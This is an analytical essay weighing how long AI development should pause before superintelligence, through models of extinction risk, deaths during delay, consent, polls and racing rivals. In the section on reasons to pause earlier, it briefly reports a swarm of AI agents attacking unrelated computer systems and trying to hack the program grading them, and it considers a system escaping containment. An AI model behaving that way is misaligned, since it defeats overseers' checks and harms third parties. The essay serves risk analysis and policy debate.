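Bostrom (2003) argued in *Astronomical Waste* that someone who counts future lives should care far more about safety than speed, even though the number of potential lives lost to delay seems at first to favour speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second's delay in settling them would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives.

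Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could cause would last years or decades. If space settlements would survive for a billion years, starting them 10 million years late would lose 1% of their value. One percentage point of extinction risk loses the same amount, so removing it is worth a delay of up to 10 million years.

By the same arithmetic, if d is 0.1%, the risk of extinction during a one-year wait is as bad as a delay of about a million years. The lost year itself hardly matters by comparison, which is why Binder's formula can leave it out.

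In the 2003 essay, Bostrom also discussed the person-affecting view. He concluded that someone who holds it must weigh the risk of people dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe, and should put more emphasis on speed. This is the central tradeoff of the 2026 paper, which Häggström writes came as a shock from a leading advocate of reducing extinction risk.

Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, argues that astronomical waste is a poor reason to slow AI. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave no intelligent life behind, but AI systems that killed everyone would still exist and might settle the galaxies themselves. Barnett thinks this would be a disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but a much smaller loss than if the galaxies were never settled.

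Barnett thinks it is a confusion to suppose that only biological minds can matter, but this objection works only for someone nearly certain that a civilisation of AI systems would be as valuable as a human one. If there is a 50% chance that the AI civilisation would be worth nothing, avoiding one percentage point of risk still justifies a delay of five million years. If that chance is 1%, avoiding the same risk justifies a delay of 100,000 years.

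He also doubts that anyone can predict the effects of a delay over billions of years, when experts disagree about what a housing policy will do in 20 years. But the long-term effects of extinction are unusually easy to predict, because humanity would not come back. A delay that lowers the risk of extinction therefore has a lasting effect.

Finally, Barnett argues that a delay would not lower the risk by much. He thinks the risk is already very low, and that planes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer mainly because people used them widely. This is a claim about p and r, so someone who accepts the argument from astronomical waste could agree with it. His claim is more convincing for today's systems than for a launch that could leave nobody to correct the mistake.

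He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. He says that nearly a billion people would die in those ten years. At the present 62 million deaths a year, the figure is closer to 620 million, still far more than the 82 million expected deaths that a one-point cut in risk would prevent. Even on the impersonal view, the ten-year delay would gain little, because with d at 0.1% waiting could add as much as one percentage point of extinction risk.

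### Caring only about people now alive

Critics of Bostrom's 2026 paper tried to show that the person-affecting view has absurd results. One commenter pointed out that earlier generations who followed it would have risked extinction for slim chances of immortality. Suppose that centuries ago, people with 40 years left to live had considered a project with a 1% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years and no benefit otherwise. A safe version of the project would have raised their remaining life expectancy to 53.6 years, so on this view they should have accepted up to a 25% risk that it killed everyone. If ten generations had each taken that risk, humanity would have had about a 5% chance of surviving them all.

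The same commenter asked how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. Almost any politician would call that a catastrophe, but nothing would be wrong with it on a strict person-affecting view that counts only people's own welfare.

Defenders of the view reply that someone who is never born loses nothing, and that helping existing people is more urgent than creating new ones. One defender cited a survey in which people asked in plain terms did not rate extinction as uniquely bad. Bostrom suggested that the view might be included in what he calls a moral parliament, where each plausible theory has some influence. He pointed out that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on people who might live in later millennia.

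That is good evidence that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but not that they don't care about them at all. So the 9.4-year wait is best read as the answer for someone who gives humanity's survival no weight of its own, and anyone who gives it some weight should wait longer.

### Old against young

People now alive also have conflicting interests, because older people are more likely to die while waiting. The next table assumes that the yearly death rate rises smoothly with age, from 0.07% at 20 to 0.5% at 50 and 6.7% at 80, roughly as in rich countries. The risk of acting starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

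| Age now | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27 years | 3% |
| 50 | 13 years | 12% |
| 80 | 1.6 years | 42% |

No launch date suits everyone. An 80-year-old has almost no chance of living another 27 years, but launching on the best date for her would expose a 20-year-old to a 42% risk he could avoid by waiting.

Sick people are in much the same position as old people. Bostrom adds that the poor and the miserable have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. He doesn't expect opinions to follow these interests exactly, partly because people care about each other. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want an earlier one for hers. He thinks such concerns roughly cancel out.

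Many governments give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, a principle that philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this principle shortens the optimal wait, because the old, the sick and the poor would all gain from an early launch. He notes that people in rich countries have more years left on average than people in poor countries, although the younger populations of poor countries narrow the gap.

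The argument depends on whether an 80-year-old with eight years left is worse off than a 20-year-old who has lived only 20. Bostrom rejects the idea that having lived fewer years gives someone a stronger claim. He imagines a ten-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose. The ten-year-old's claim doesn't seem stronger, so he suggests comparing whole lifespans rather than years lived so far. In rich countries, people now around 80 probably have the shortest expected lifespans, because the young will benefit from decades of medical progress. This comparison therefore also favours an earlier launch.

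But it compares the lives people would have without superintelligence. If the launch fails tomorrow and kills everyone, the 80-year-old will have had 80 years and the 20-year-old only 20. Someone who gives priority to whoever ends up with the shortest life should therefore worry most about the young, and wait longer.

What Bostrom calls the "full cup" view also favours a longer wait. It holds that dying before about 70 is bad, but that living much beyond 70 adds little. With the death rates above, a 20-year-old can expect about 46.5 of the 50 years before her seventieth birthday. A successful launch could raise this only to about 49, so for the sake of a longer life she should accept a risk of at most 5%, even if the alternative were never launching. (She might accept more for a better life.)

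Bostrom thinks the view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which superintelligence might cure. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. If very ill people value their time that highly, healthy people of the same age presumably would too. This is a good answer to the claim that later years are worth little, but it doesn't settle whether it is fair to risk a young person's first 70 years to give an old person more years.

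### Killing 97% of people

According to a footnote to Bostrom's simplest model, which has a 97% break-even risk, the risk can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. One commenter used this to attack the whole approach. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years. The average is 42 years, the same as for a 97% chance that everyone dies and better than the 40 years without a launch, yet almost everyone would call such a launch monstrous.

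The commenter went further and argued that a 97% chance of killing everyone is even worse than the certain massacre, which would leave about 250 million survivors who could have children. The philosopher Derek Parfit had similarly compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He argued that the step from 99% to 100% is much worse than the step from peace to 99%, because only extinction also destroys the whole future.

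Bostrom replied that his simplest model shows only the effect on life expectancy, and that he never meant it to prove a 97% risk acceptable. It leaves out how years are shared among people and the diminishing value of extra years. He added that killing a random group of people may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes even if everyone had the same chance.

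The first part of the reply is correct but doesn't defend the later models. In the base case, the best launch has a 19% risk of killing everyone, which, as the commenter also noted, equals killing about 1.5 billion people for certain in expected deaths. The distinction between killing people and allowing them to die is also a better defense for a government that fails to stop a launch than for the company that carries it out.

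Yet doing something that is almost certain to kill many people is not always monstrous. Surgeons who operate on a thousand heart patients, each with a 30% risk of death, know that about 300 will die. Nobody accuses them of sacrificing those patients to save the rest, because every patient agreed to the operation and had it for her own benefit. The 97% case is horrifying partly because so many people die and partly because nobody asked for their consent. The equivalence shows that expected years can't by themselves justify a launch, though they may still be the right measure of each person's interests.

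### Medical consent and consent for everyone

A patient who is able to decide can refuse even an operation that would save her life. The heart patient may turn down surgery that would raise her life expectancy from five years to 14, and that gain alone does not entitle her surgeon to operate.

Medical consent rules have exceptions for patients who can't decide. If an unconscious patient would die before anyone could ask her, doctors may give the treatment that can't wait, unless they know she would have refused it. If she is unlikely to recover the ability to decide, a relative or other representative usually helps choose what she would have wanted, or what is best for her if nobody knows. Parents normally decide for young children.

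The exception for emergencies does not fit superintelligence well. Most adults can say whether they consent, and if the best launch date is nine years away, there is time to ask them. The case would be closer to an emergency only if the danger of waiting rose too quickly to hold a vote.

Children are a harder case. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and they have the most to gain from a long wait, so parents should want a later date for their children than for themselves. People also misjudge what others want. In the study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, representatives consistently underestimated how unwilling the patients were to give up some of their remaining life for better health.

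Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares AI companies to a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse, but the driver at least asks. Häggström acknowledges that AI could bring far greater benefits than five minutes saved, but says that far more lives are at stake too.

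Häggström doesn't think medical consent can simply extend to everyone on Earth. If each person had a veto, one refusal could stop any project that affected the whole world. Without vetoes, some people would face the risk without having agreed to it, which the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues should not be called informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it well.

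A majority vote would still impose a choice on the losers. One heart patient can have surgery even if another refuses, but if most people refuse a launch, an 80-year-old who wanted it will probably die without the cure. If most people accept it and it fails, those who refused will die with everyone else. Most people think exposing others to a new deadly risk needs a stronger justification than withholding a possible cure, which is a good reason to require consent for the launch rather than for the delay.

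Consenting to one risk also does not mean consenting to a series of them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept from continued AI development, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström points out that a company could wrongly apply that figure to each new model separately. After 35 releases with a 2% risk each, humanity would more likely than not be extinct.

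### What people would want

Häggström also objects that Bostrom's calculations do not reflect what people want. He guesses that if you asked people what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, most would reject even 1% and think the question crazy. A defender of the calculations could answer that people are confused about their own interests. Häggström calls this paternalism, and says he does not favour paternalism that accepts a 95% risk of killing everyone.

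In the online discussion of his paper, Bostrom agreed that people want things his model leaves out, such as the world not ending. He said this preference belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimise extinction risk, which he had set aside. When a commenter complained that he treated the patient's wishes as irrelevant, he replied that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still use an analysis of the tradeoffs. He thought the process that decides the launch would probably not be the fairest or most legitimate one, so it was useful to work out how people with different interests should try to influence it.

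An analysis can be useful no matter who decides. But if most people strongly want humanity to continue, a model that omits this wish is an incomplete guide even to the interests of people now alive.

Polls give some evidence of what people want, and most show support for going more slowly. A poll described in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) found that 64% of Americans held this view in autumn 2026, while 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67% of 1,509 American adults favoured a temporary pause on AI that could outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place, and 16% opposed one.

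Few people seem to want to give up AI altogether. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that most of 1,007 likely voters preferred measures for safe deployment to either a ban or almost no regulation.

In a Gallup poll, about 80% of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development. The question did not mention that a slower pace might delay cures, so we can infer little from the answers about how many deaths people would accept during a wait.

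The clearest figure for acceptable risk comes from Australia. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 94% of 933 people expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is one in 30 million per flight. If the risk from a launch started at 50% and fell by 10% a year, it would take 157 years to meet that standard, and almost nobody now alive would live to see it. The standard is far stricter than even the 1% threshold on the impersonal view.

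Noetel says that experts' estimates put the risk from AI at 4,000 times that of flying, as if five large airliners crashed every day. *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (University of Queensland, 2026) puts deaths from flying at about 150 a year, so the comparison implies about 600,000 expected deaths a year from AI. That is a terrible number, but it is about 1% of the 62 million people who die each year from all causes. The comparison has the same weakness as the Russian roulette analogy, because passengers can refuse to board a dangerous plane and stay as healthy as before.

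A poll could measure the tradeoff directly. It could tell people how many would die during each wait, then ask them to choose between, for example, a launch in nine years with a 19% risk of killing everyone and a launch in 38 years with a 1% risk. Until pollsters ask such questions, majorities for a pause are evidence that people want some delay, but not of how long a delay they want. Americans and Australians are less than 5% of the world's population, so their answers could not provide the worldwide majority that Häggström asks for.

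## Choosing the stage and length of an AI pause

The calculations so far assume that people could launch superintelligence today, but developers still have to build it. A pause could come before they start building it, during the work, or after they finish but before they release it. If a year's delay postpones a cure for ageing and disease by a year, it leads to about 62 million more deaths whichever stage it comes at, but it may improve safety much more at one stage than at another.

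### What the main proposals ask for

In March 2023, the signatories of an open letter asked AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, for at least six months. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could therefore greatly reduce the risk.

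Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who consider superintelligence almost certain to kill everyone, want an indefinite global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes that they still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a team of genetically engineered geniuses has worked out how to do it safely.

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets out four options for the US government. The simplest is a temporary ban on improving the most advanced models, during which companies could use their chips only to serve customers. Another would reserve, for example, 70% of each company's computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research. A third would forbid companies to use an AI model for AI research until nine months after its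 training ended. The paper favours the fourth, a monthly risk cap, if regulators could run it well. Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that risk below, say, 1% a month.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, by the think tank IFP's count, asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development. They did not propose a length for a pause. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) favour a similar strategy, in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now but build the ability to regulate well if the need becomes clear. This keeps a pause possible without delaying any cure.

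Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but wants legal speed limits on AI that improves itself. He proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build the next one, Parekh reports in *AI* (2026). Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The 14-day wait could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

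| Proposal | Length | Stage | What ends it | Implied belief about safety progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | at least six months | before training models stronger than GPT-4 | a date, with shared safety rules ready by then | research on weak models is useful |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's ban, 2025 | unlimited | long before superintelligence | no stated test | almost none with current methods |
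| Forecasters' four options, August 2026 | about a year for the US alone, perhaps decades by treaty | from the point where AI fully automates coding | a low enough estimated risk, or a rival about to overtake | a year could cut the risk from 75% to about 40% |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | not stated | as AI automates AI research | not stated | more time may help, at no stated rate |
| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | 60 to 90 days for each new model | after training, before the model helps build the next | a date | fast, now that models are worth studying |

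The case for a permanent ban depends more on pessimism about research than about the danger. Even if the starting risk is 99% and research cuts it by only 1% a year, the best wait for people now alive is 36 years. They should wait forever only if research doesn't reduce the risk at all. People who also care about humanity's survival should wait longer, but they too have a reason to launch eventually if the risk keeps falling.

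### Safety work on a finished system

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once a system is ready to launch. Until then, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which of their methods will still apply. Once they have the real system, they can run it under tight restrictions, see how it fails, and use its abilities to help with the research. Progress soon slows again because researchers solve the easiest problems first.

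His multiphase model therefore has a Phase 1, before the system is ready, and a Phase 2, after it is ready. Phase 2 has four parts. Progress is very fast for weeks or months in 2a and still fast for about a year in 2b. It returns to roughly its Phase 1 speed for several years in 2c, then becomes very slow in 2d.

The formula for the acting threshold works for each part separately because it depends only on the current rate of progress. The table applies it to the scenario from Bostrom's paper in which risk falls by 70% a year at first and later by only 2% a year. Remaining life expectancy is 40 years before a launch and 1,400 after a success, with no discounting.

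| Part of Phase 2 | Length | Yearly fall in the risk | Keep waiting if the risk is above | Share of the starting risk left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% | 2% | 70% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 8% | 52% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% | 32% | 40% |
| 2d | no limit | 2% | 54% | keeps falling slowly |

If the starting risk is 50%, it falls to 26% by the end of 2b. That is below the 32% that would justify waiting through 2c, so people should launch then, after 1.3 years. If the starting risk is 80%, it is still 42% at the end of 2b, so people should also wait through 2c and launch after 6.3 years, when the risk is 32%. Bostrom's full model, which also includes discounting, a better life after success and risk aversion, gives the same two pauses.

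Across his eight scenarios, with the system zero to 20 years away, the best pause is often months or a few years, but the gain can still be large. With a 50% starting risk, the 16-month pause raises expected years of life from 700 to about 1,000. If the risk fell by a steady 10% a year, a pause of the same length would raise them only to 766.

In the model, the stage at which developers pause can also greatly affect the risk. Suppose the system is five years away, a launch today would carry a 50% risk, and research in Phase 1 cuts that risk by 5% a year. Developers could pause for 16 months before building the system and launch it as soon as it is ready, or build it without stopping and pause for 16 months before the launch. Both plans lead to a launch in 6.3 years, after the same number of deaths. The risk at launch is 36% with the early pause and 20% with the late one.

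### Hurrying to the pause

Bostrom then lets the decision-maker shorten Phase 1 as well, and sums up the resulting advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many scenarios, the best launch date is earlier than if developers neither hurried nor paused. In one, where the system is five years away by default, the best plan is to build it at once and then pause for 1.3 years, so it launches 3.7 years early. In other scenarios, the best plan is to hurry through part of Phase 1 but pause for so long that the launch comes later than it would by default.

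The case for hurrying is much weaker than the case for the pause. In the five-year example, the late pause alone gives 960 expected years. Skipping Phase 1 as well raises this by 4%, to 1,002, but increases the risk at launch from 20% to 26%. Leaving aside other causes of extinction, hurrying is the worse choice for anyone who values humanity's survival at more than about half of what a safe launch today is worth to people now alive. If the starting risk is between about 61% and 79%, hurrying through only part of Phase 1 is best even for people now alive. Above about 79%, hurrying doesn't help them at all, because the danger makes all five years of the slower research worthwhile.

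Hurrying is also risky if the pause might not happen. If developers rush to finish the system and then launch it immediately, people get 700 expected years, compared with 762 if developers take the full five years and launch without pausing. With these figures, hurrying is better only if the pause has at least a 60% chance of happening.

### Reasons to pause earlier

The AI Futures Project would start pacing in earnest once companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI, a point it calls Automated Coder. Its members' median estimates for reaching that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start strict pacing now, but all favour an immediate trial of something milder.

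Several of the reasons given for starting early are institutional. A government that plans to wait for Automated Coder may change its mind, or may not recognise the milestone until AI has passed more dangerous ones. Early pacing sets a precedent, gives regulators practice, and gives companies time to improve their security. If companies race ahead with poor security, China could steal their most capable models soon after they build them.

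Bostrom warns, however, that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. The forecasters acknowledge that a constant limit on computing power for AI research adds most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. They would rather have that time later, when smarter AI can help with the safety work and moving too fast is more dangerous. This is close to Bostrom's argument, but they would slow down well before anyone has a finished system.

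Perhaps the best reason for an early pause is that a powerful system might escape while researchers are studying it. Bostrom's multiphase model leaves this out because it counts no danger from the system until developers launch it. Amodei describes a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the program that graded them. The damage was small, but he thinks a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could have caused a catastrophe.

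In the five-year example, the late pause loses its whole advantage over the early one if the finished system has a chance of only 1.4% each month of escaping and killing everyone. People should therefore want the pause before the system exists unless they trust developers to contain it.

### A stock of safety knowledge

The economist Li Gan builds the danger before a launch into a model of the period between Automated Coder and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan divides that danger into a state hazard, from having the current model in use, and a step hazard, from each advance to a stronger one. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces both:

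monthly hazard = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S).

Here h is the state hazard of the current model without any safety knowledge, k is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and the pace is units of capability gained per month. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. If the monthly hazards add up to H over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

Slower development spreads the same steps over more months. By itself, this adds state hazard without changing the total step hazard, so it makes people safer only if research during the extra months reduces the danger by more than those months add.

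In Gan's main scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, so the total hazard H is 1.39. Three-quarters of that hazard comes in the last three months, when the models are most capable. Companies could instead pause for 12 months at the start and continue safety research. Each month of research would remove 8.3% of all later hazard, so the year would cut it to 36%, or 0.49. The pause itself would add only 0.02, because the first models are not very dangerous. The total of 0.51 gives a 40% chance of catastrophe.

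The 75% and the 40% are judgements that the AI Futures Project offered as an example, and its 40% was for a system of risk caps. Gan assumed that the caps would work as well as a 12-month pause, then solved for the monthly rate that would produce 40%. The 8.3% is therefore the forecasters' guess expressed as a monthly rate, and is not evidence that a year's pause would nearly halve the risk.

It is also an optimistic guess compared with Bostrom's. A monthly fall of 8.3% compounds to 64% in a year, while in the scenario above the risk falls by 43% in the first year of Phase 2. Estimates of the danger differ even more. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10%.

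A one-year pause could be worthwhile even at those lower figures. If 2.5% of people die each year and research is as productive as Gan assumes, the pause increases the expected years of life for people now alive whenever the full-speed risk is above about 4%. If research is half as productive, the risk has to be above about 6%.

### When to pause in Gan's model

If the rate of learning is constant, an early month of research is worth more than a late one because it protects more of the development still to come. Early models are also less dangerous, so waiting adds less risk. A later pause could be better if stronger models make safety research more productive, as Bostrom expects, or if lessons from early models don't apply to later ones.

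Gan tests both for a 12-month pause in which companies move the computing power they had used for capability research into safety research. This makes them learn at about twice the usual rate, so the pause reduces the risk by more than in the main scenario. The risk without a pause is 75% in every row.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
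|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | all | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| tripled | all | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| unchanged | half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| tripled | half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Starting the pause late is clearly better only when research becomes more productive and early knowledge also fades. Even then, the gain over pausing immediately is about three percentage points. Losing half of the early knowledge has a much larger effect because it doubles the risk that remains after an immediate pause. How well safety methods carry over to stronger models therefore matters more here than the month the pause starts.

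Waiting to pause until the system is finished, as Bostrom suggests, would expose people in Gan's scenario to more than a 40% chance of catastrophe in the first month, because state hazard alone is by then about 0.6 a month. Gan chose this steep rise in danger to match the forecasters' example. Neither the rise nor Bostrom's assumption that a finished system does no harm until its launch is based on measurements.

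### Promising a risk ceiling and a deadline

A regulator might want to promise that the monthly risk will stay below a ceiling and that development will finish by a deadline, before a rival can catch up. Gan shows that if safety research is too unproductive, no policy can achieve both.

In the main scenario, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month without any safety knowledge. Gan's ceiling is 0.049 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Safety research therefore has to cut the hazard by a factor of 57, which takes almost six halvings. With every chip working on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. If a is the true productivity of safety research as a fraction of the assumed one, the minimum time is

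T = 17.2/a months.

Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the rival allows another 12, so the deadline is 30 months. If a is below 0.57, the safety work alone takes longer than 30 months. The regulator then has to accept more danger or more delay, or find a better way to do safety research. Pausing at a different stage can't help, because the companies need the same amount of knowledge whenever they pause.

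The 17.2 months also leave no computing power for developing the AI. Gan proposes a plan that companies could carry out, in which they spend the first year entirely on safety and then follow the original path of development a year late. Computing power quadruples in that year, so developing at the original speed takes only an eighth of it instead of half, and companies can use the rest for safety. They can keep both promises under this plan if a is at least 0.69. For values between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan has neither found a plan that works nor proved that none exists.

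At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If the regulator could be sure that research is at least as productive as assumed in the scenario, it could choose a plan with 7.5 months of initial safety work, which would leave the same risk but reduce customers' loss to 4.1%. Better evidence about safety research would therefore reduce what customers lose from a pause and make the pause easier to plan.

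A ceiling without a deadline can lead to a very long pause. If companies slow down just enough to stay under Gan's ceiling, the delay is 12 months when research is as productive as assumed, 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter. At half the assumed productivity, the ceiling raises the total risk by 6.6 percentage points, because companies spend much longer operating dangerous models.

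A monthly cap also permits a lot of total risk. If three companies each ran the forecasters' example risk of 1% a month, the chance of catastrophe could reach 42% in 18 months and 59% in 30. A regulator who wants to limit total risk should cap it directly, so that a longer development period would require a lower monthly risk.

### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei's waiting period works like the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule, since both limit which models can help with AI research. Gan's results for such rules are mixed. A rule strict enough to delay development by a year raises the risk by 17 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing, because most of the delay comes late, when the models are most dangerous. Across ten sets of assumptions about safety research, the rule's effect ranges from a 12-point rise in risk to a 36-point fall. A pause that moves computing power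 into safety research early is more reliable, lowering the risk by 21 to 68 points across the same ten sets.

In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by almost five points even if safety research achieves nothing. Companies gain computing power while they wait, so they later pass through the dangerous levels of capability faster. This lowers the risk only if moving faster does not make each step more dangerous. Bostrom assumes the opposite when he lists a build-up of unused computing power as one way a pause could backfire, and his assumption is the safer one to plan for.

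In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds Anthropic's 14 days almost laughably short. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver has to stop, not just slow down. He supposes, optimistically, that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Anthropic's model, Claude, to reach a critical level.

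Six waits of 14 days total 12 weeks. Even if all of that were extra time for safety research at the start, at Gan's rate the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 67%. Six waits of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months, which would lower it to between 40% and 27%. The real gains would be smaller, since companies could continue capability research with older models during each wait. So Häggström is right that 14 days is far too little if the danger is near 75%, but his argument is much weaker against the longer waits that Amodei wants in law.

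A short wait can be worthwhile even if it lowers the risk only slightly. If a 90-day wait postpones a cure by the full 90 days, about 15 million more people die. A 0.2% risk of killing everyone carries about as many expected deaths, so lowering the risk by a little more than 0.2 percentage points would justify the wait. For a 14-day wait, the threshold is 0.03 points. Anyone who thinks AI has even a few per cent chance of killing everyone should find it easy to support waits of this length, provided researchers have something useful to do in the time.

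### Checking for a better date further away

The best date near the one a planner is considering may not be the best date overall. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model of growth and extinction so that society in the model could make AI safer by pausing, and corrected the result in 2025. The original solution was a local optimum, better than any nearby choice, but Houlden had mistaken it for the global optimum, the best choice of all. The heart patient would make the same mistake if she compared only short delays and missed a much safer technique due in a year.

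Gan's model has a similar problem when early safety knowledge becomes less useful as AI advances. A short pause can then raise the risk even though a longer one starting on the same day would lower it. Gan proves that, for any starting date, no intermediate length gives a lower risk than both extremes. People who want the lowest risk should therefore compare no pause with the longest one they can sustain, instead of asking whether one more month would help.

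## Allowing for rivals and for pauses that do not end

Nobody can operate on the heart patient while she decides, but with superintelligence, a rival company or country may launch its own system during the wait and expose everyone to its risk. A pause that people agreed to for good reasons can also continue long after a launch has become safe enough.

### When a rival may launch first

Suppose a rival launches at a yearly rate L, and its launch has a risk pR of killing everyone. The first launch determines the outcome for everyone, and if it succeeds, everyone gets the same cure whoever launched. To keep the formula short, we ignore m1 and the years people live during the wait, and count only a person's chance of living to see a successful launch.

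Launching now gives a chance of 1 − p. As in the basic formula, safety progress during a wait raises it at the rate rp, and deaths lower it at the rate m0(1 − p). The rival adds a third change. At the rate L, it launches and replaces a chance of 1 − p with one of 1 − pR, a change of p − pR. At the best date these balance:

rp − m0(1 − p) + L(p − pR) = 0

p* = (m0 + L pR)/(m0 + L + r).

This threshold is an average of 100%, pR and zero, weighted by m0, L and r. The more likely the rival is to launch, the closer the threshold moves to the rival's risk. Bostrom's simple model has no rival, so neither the formula nor the figures below come from his paper. The figures use the base case, in which the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

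| Rival's yearly rate, L | Rival's risk, pR | Acting threshold, p* | Best wait if the rival hasn't launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 19% | 9.1 years |
| 0.05 | 60% | 30% | 4.7 years |
| 0.2 | 60% | 44% | 1.2 years |
| 0.5 | 60% | 52% | none |
| 0.5 | 10% | 12% | 13.6 years |

If the rival's launch rate, L, is 0.5 per year, there is a 39% chance that it launches within a year. If its launch would carry a 60% risk, people should then launch immediately, even at a 50% risk. An agreement that cuts L to 0.05 makes it worth waiting almost five years. With these figures, some waiting is worthwhile whenever L is below 0.4, so an agreement can be useful even if the rival might still cheat.

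The last row shows that a safer rival is a reason to wait longer. If the rival is equally dangerous at every date (pR = p), the terms in L cancel and the threshold goes back to 19%. So a rival gives people a reason to hurry only if they think it is more dangerous than they are, or if they want to win.

Both sides can easily believe that the other is more dangerous. Suppose two countries each put their own risk at 50% and the other's at 60%, so at least one is wrong about which is safer, and both risks fall by 10% a year. If they waited nine years, each could launch at what it thinks would be about 19%. But the first country would rather launch after eight years, at 22%, than let the second launch after nine, at what it thinks would be 23%. The second country can anticipate this, and would rather launch after seven years, at 24%, than let the first launch after eight, at what it thinks would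 be 26%. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so both launch today. By the launching country's own estimate, launching now instead of in nine years lowers each person's chance of living to see a success from 64% to 50%.

### Racing when everyone shares the ruin

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models rivals who race even when they agree about the danger, because the winner keeps the prize. Two players can each launch at a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and the first to launch gets a prize V. Otherwise both players suffer a loss D. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

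first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D.

The loss from ruin is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose launching costs 1, the system is safe half the time and ruin costs each player 10. Both players race once the prize is worth more than 2, but a launch has a positive expected value for the winner only if the prize is worth more than 12. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region", where players launch although they expect to lose by it. If ruin costs 100 instead of 10, the lower figure is still 2 and the upper one rises to 102. (Tan's proof that the region widens subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, but the result is right.)

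The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one player holds back, the other launches at once with the same risk. If the other would also hold back, not launching avoids ruin altogether, and D counts in full. The model therefore fits the last days of a race better than the years before it. Tan mentions a RAND study in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that restraint can be stable if the danger outweighs the advantage of going first. Tan explains that their result differs because they modelled the choice before the race begins.

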